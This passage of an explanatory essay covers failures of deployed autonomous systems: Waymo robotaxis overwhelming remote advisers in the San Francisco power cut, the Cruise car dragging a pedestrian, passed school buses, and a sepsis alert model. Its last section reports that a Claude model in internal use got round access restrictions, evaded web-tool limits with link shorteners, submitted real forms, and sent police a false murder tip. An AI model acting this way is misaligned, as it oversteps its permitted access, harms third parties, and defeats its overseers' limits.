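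A supervisor can therefore be partly absent. A safety driver can respond within a second or so to a danger that the car has missed. A remote adviser mainly helps when the car requests it, which requires the car to detect its own uncertainty. Stopping to request help is a form of abstention, but the car has to wait somewhere on the street, and the adviser may be busy with other cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

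On 20 December 2025, a power cut disabled traffic lights across large parts of San Francisco. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a junction with dark lights as a four-way stop, where every vehicle halts and then goes in turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But they sometimes sent staff a request for confirmation before crossing, and so many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind. Cars waited in streets that were already congested. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five of them crowded the junction outside his home, and that his own ride had to swerve through them to reach him.

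The requests caused trouble because they came together. Suppose 10 advisers each need a minute per request. They can handle 600 requests an hour, which is ample for a fleet of 1,000 cars if each car asks once every few hours. But if 300 cars reach dark junctions and ask for help within the same ten minutes, the advisers can answer only 100 of them in that time. The other 200 are left in the road, and the last of these waits another 20 minutes. The shift is mild for each car, but the surge in requests makes it severe for the advisers. A company that sized its team by the average rate of requests would not anticipate this.

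According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), the outage also knocked out cellular networks, and robotaxis need a connection to reach their remote staff. An earthquake or flood could change the roads and cut off the supervisor at the same time.

According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some waiting robotaxis also blocked others, so clearing the street could mean moving particular cars first. Advisers who deal with each car separately may find this difficult. Stopping to wait was the safe choice for one car, but it added to the problem when many cars did it.

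Calculating a success rate from the 7,000 successful crossings also requires the number of cars that stalled at dark signals. If 70 had stalled, about 1 attempt in 100 would have failed, and if 700 had stalled, about 1 in 11. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo did not give the number in its public remarks to state regulators the following month.

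Crash statistics may show none of this, because they include a stopped car only if something hits it. A policy that stops too often can therefore have an excellent crash record, even if one of its cars blocks a fire engine for ten minutes.

During the outage, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park so that they could return to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. It then updated the software to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it was developing rules for remote operators, CBT News reported. The update should help if the power fails again, but it is not evidence of how the fleet would handle a different emergency.

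### Failures without a request for help

Remote advice offers little protection when a car's software misclassifies a situation with high confidence. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked but struck her and stopped. It then began to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. Engineers who investigated for Cruise found that the software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, after which leaving the traffic lane would have been sensible.

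Robotaxis often pull over when they cannot safely continue, so the failure was in the fallback itself. The sequence of events that led to it also almost never occurs in ordinary driving. A safety driver would probably have felt the impact and kept the car stopped. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, and the company ended driverless operation that month.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian, and in 2024 the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty over the omission. Researchers who use the federal database depend on companies to describe their own failures accurately. The database also doesn't allow a fair comparison of Cruise's safety with Waymo's. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes of driverless Cruise cars, but they could not calculate a crash rate without comparable mileage.

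Waymo's cars made a different kind of mistake around school buses. American drivers must stop when a school bus halts with its red lights flashing, because children may be crossing. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after officials in Texas reported that its cars had illegally passed stopped buses, and CBT News adds that the issue prompted a federal investigation. Austin's school district had counted about 20 violations since August, several of them after Waymo had already changed the software to prevent them. (A software recall is an update, and the cars need not return to a workshop.)

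Drivers can pass most vehicles stopped at the kerb with care, but a bus with flashing lights is an exception, and the lights take up only a small part of the view. When a driverless car passes such a bus, the cause could be a network that learned the common case too well, but it could equally be a written rule about when a bus counts as stopped. The public accounts do not settle which, because records from the street show only the outcome.

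The violations also did not show up in the crash rate, because Waymo knew of no injuries. People noticed them because the buses carried cameras. Dangerous behaviour can continue for months without a collision, especially if the danger is rare, so evaluators need to consider traffic violations and near misses alongside crash statistics.

### Hospital alerts and language-model agents

Medicine has a well-documented case of dataset shift in deployment. Many American hospitals use a program that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Finlayson and colleagues reported in 2021 that the University of Michigan's hospital switched its program off in April 2020 because it was raising many false alarms. COVID-19 had changed the patients and weakened the link between fever and bacterial sepsis. The same temperature now called for a different prediction,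 so this was concept shift as well as a change in the mix of patients. The program only made predictions, and doctors and nurses still decided on treatment, so its errors could not lead it into new states as a driverless car's wrong turn can. Staff could also notice that the alerts had become unreliable.

Language-model agents sometimes act without anyone checking each action before it takes effect. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which its model Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool. Some of the sites belonged to government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. In one case, on 18 July 2026, Claude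 Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. An invented message would have done no harm on a mock website, so the agent needed to recognise that a real page called for a different action. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic discovered the incident 72 days later and has since cut off live web access in its internal evaluations. These cases show that such actions happen outside controlled tests, but their rate can't be calculated without knowing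 how many tasks the agents carried out.
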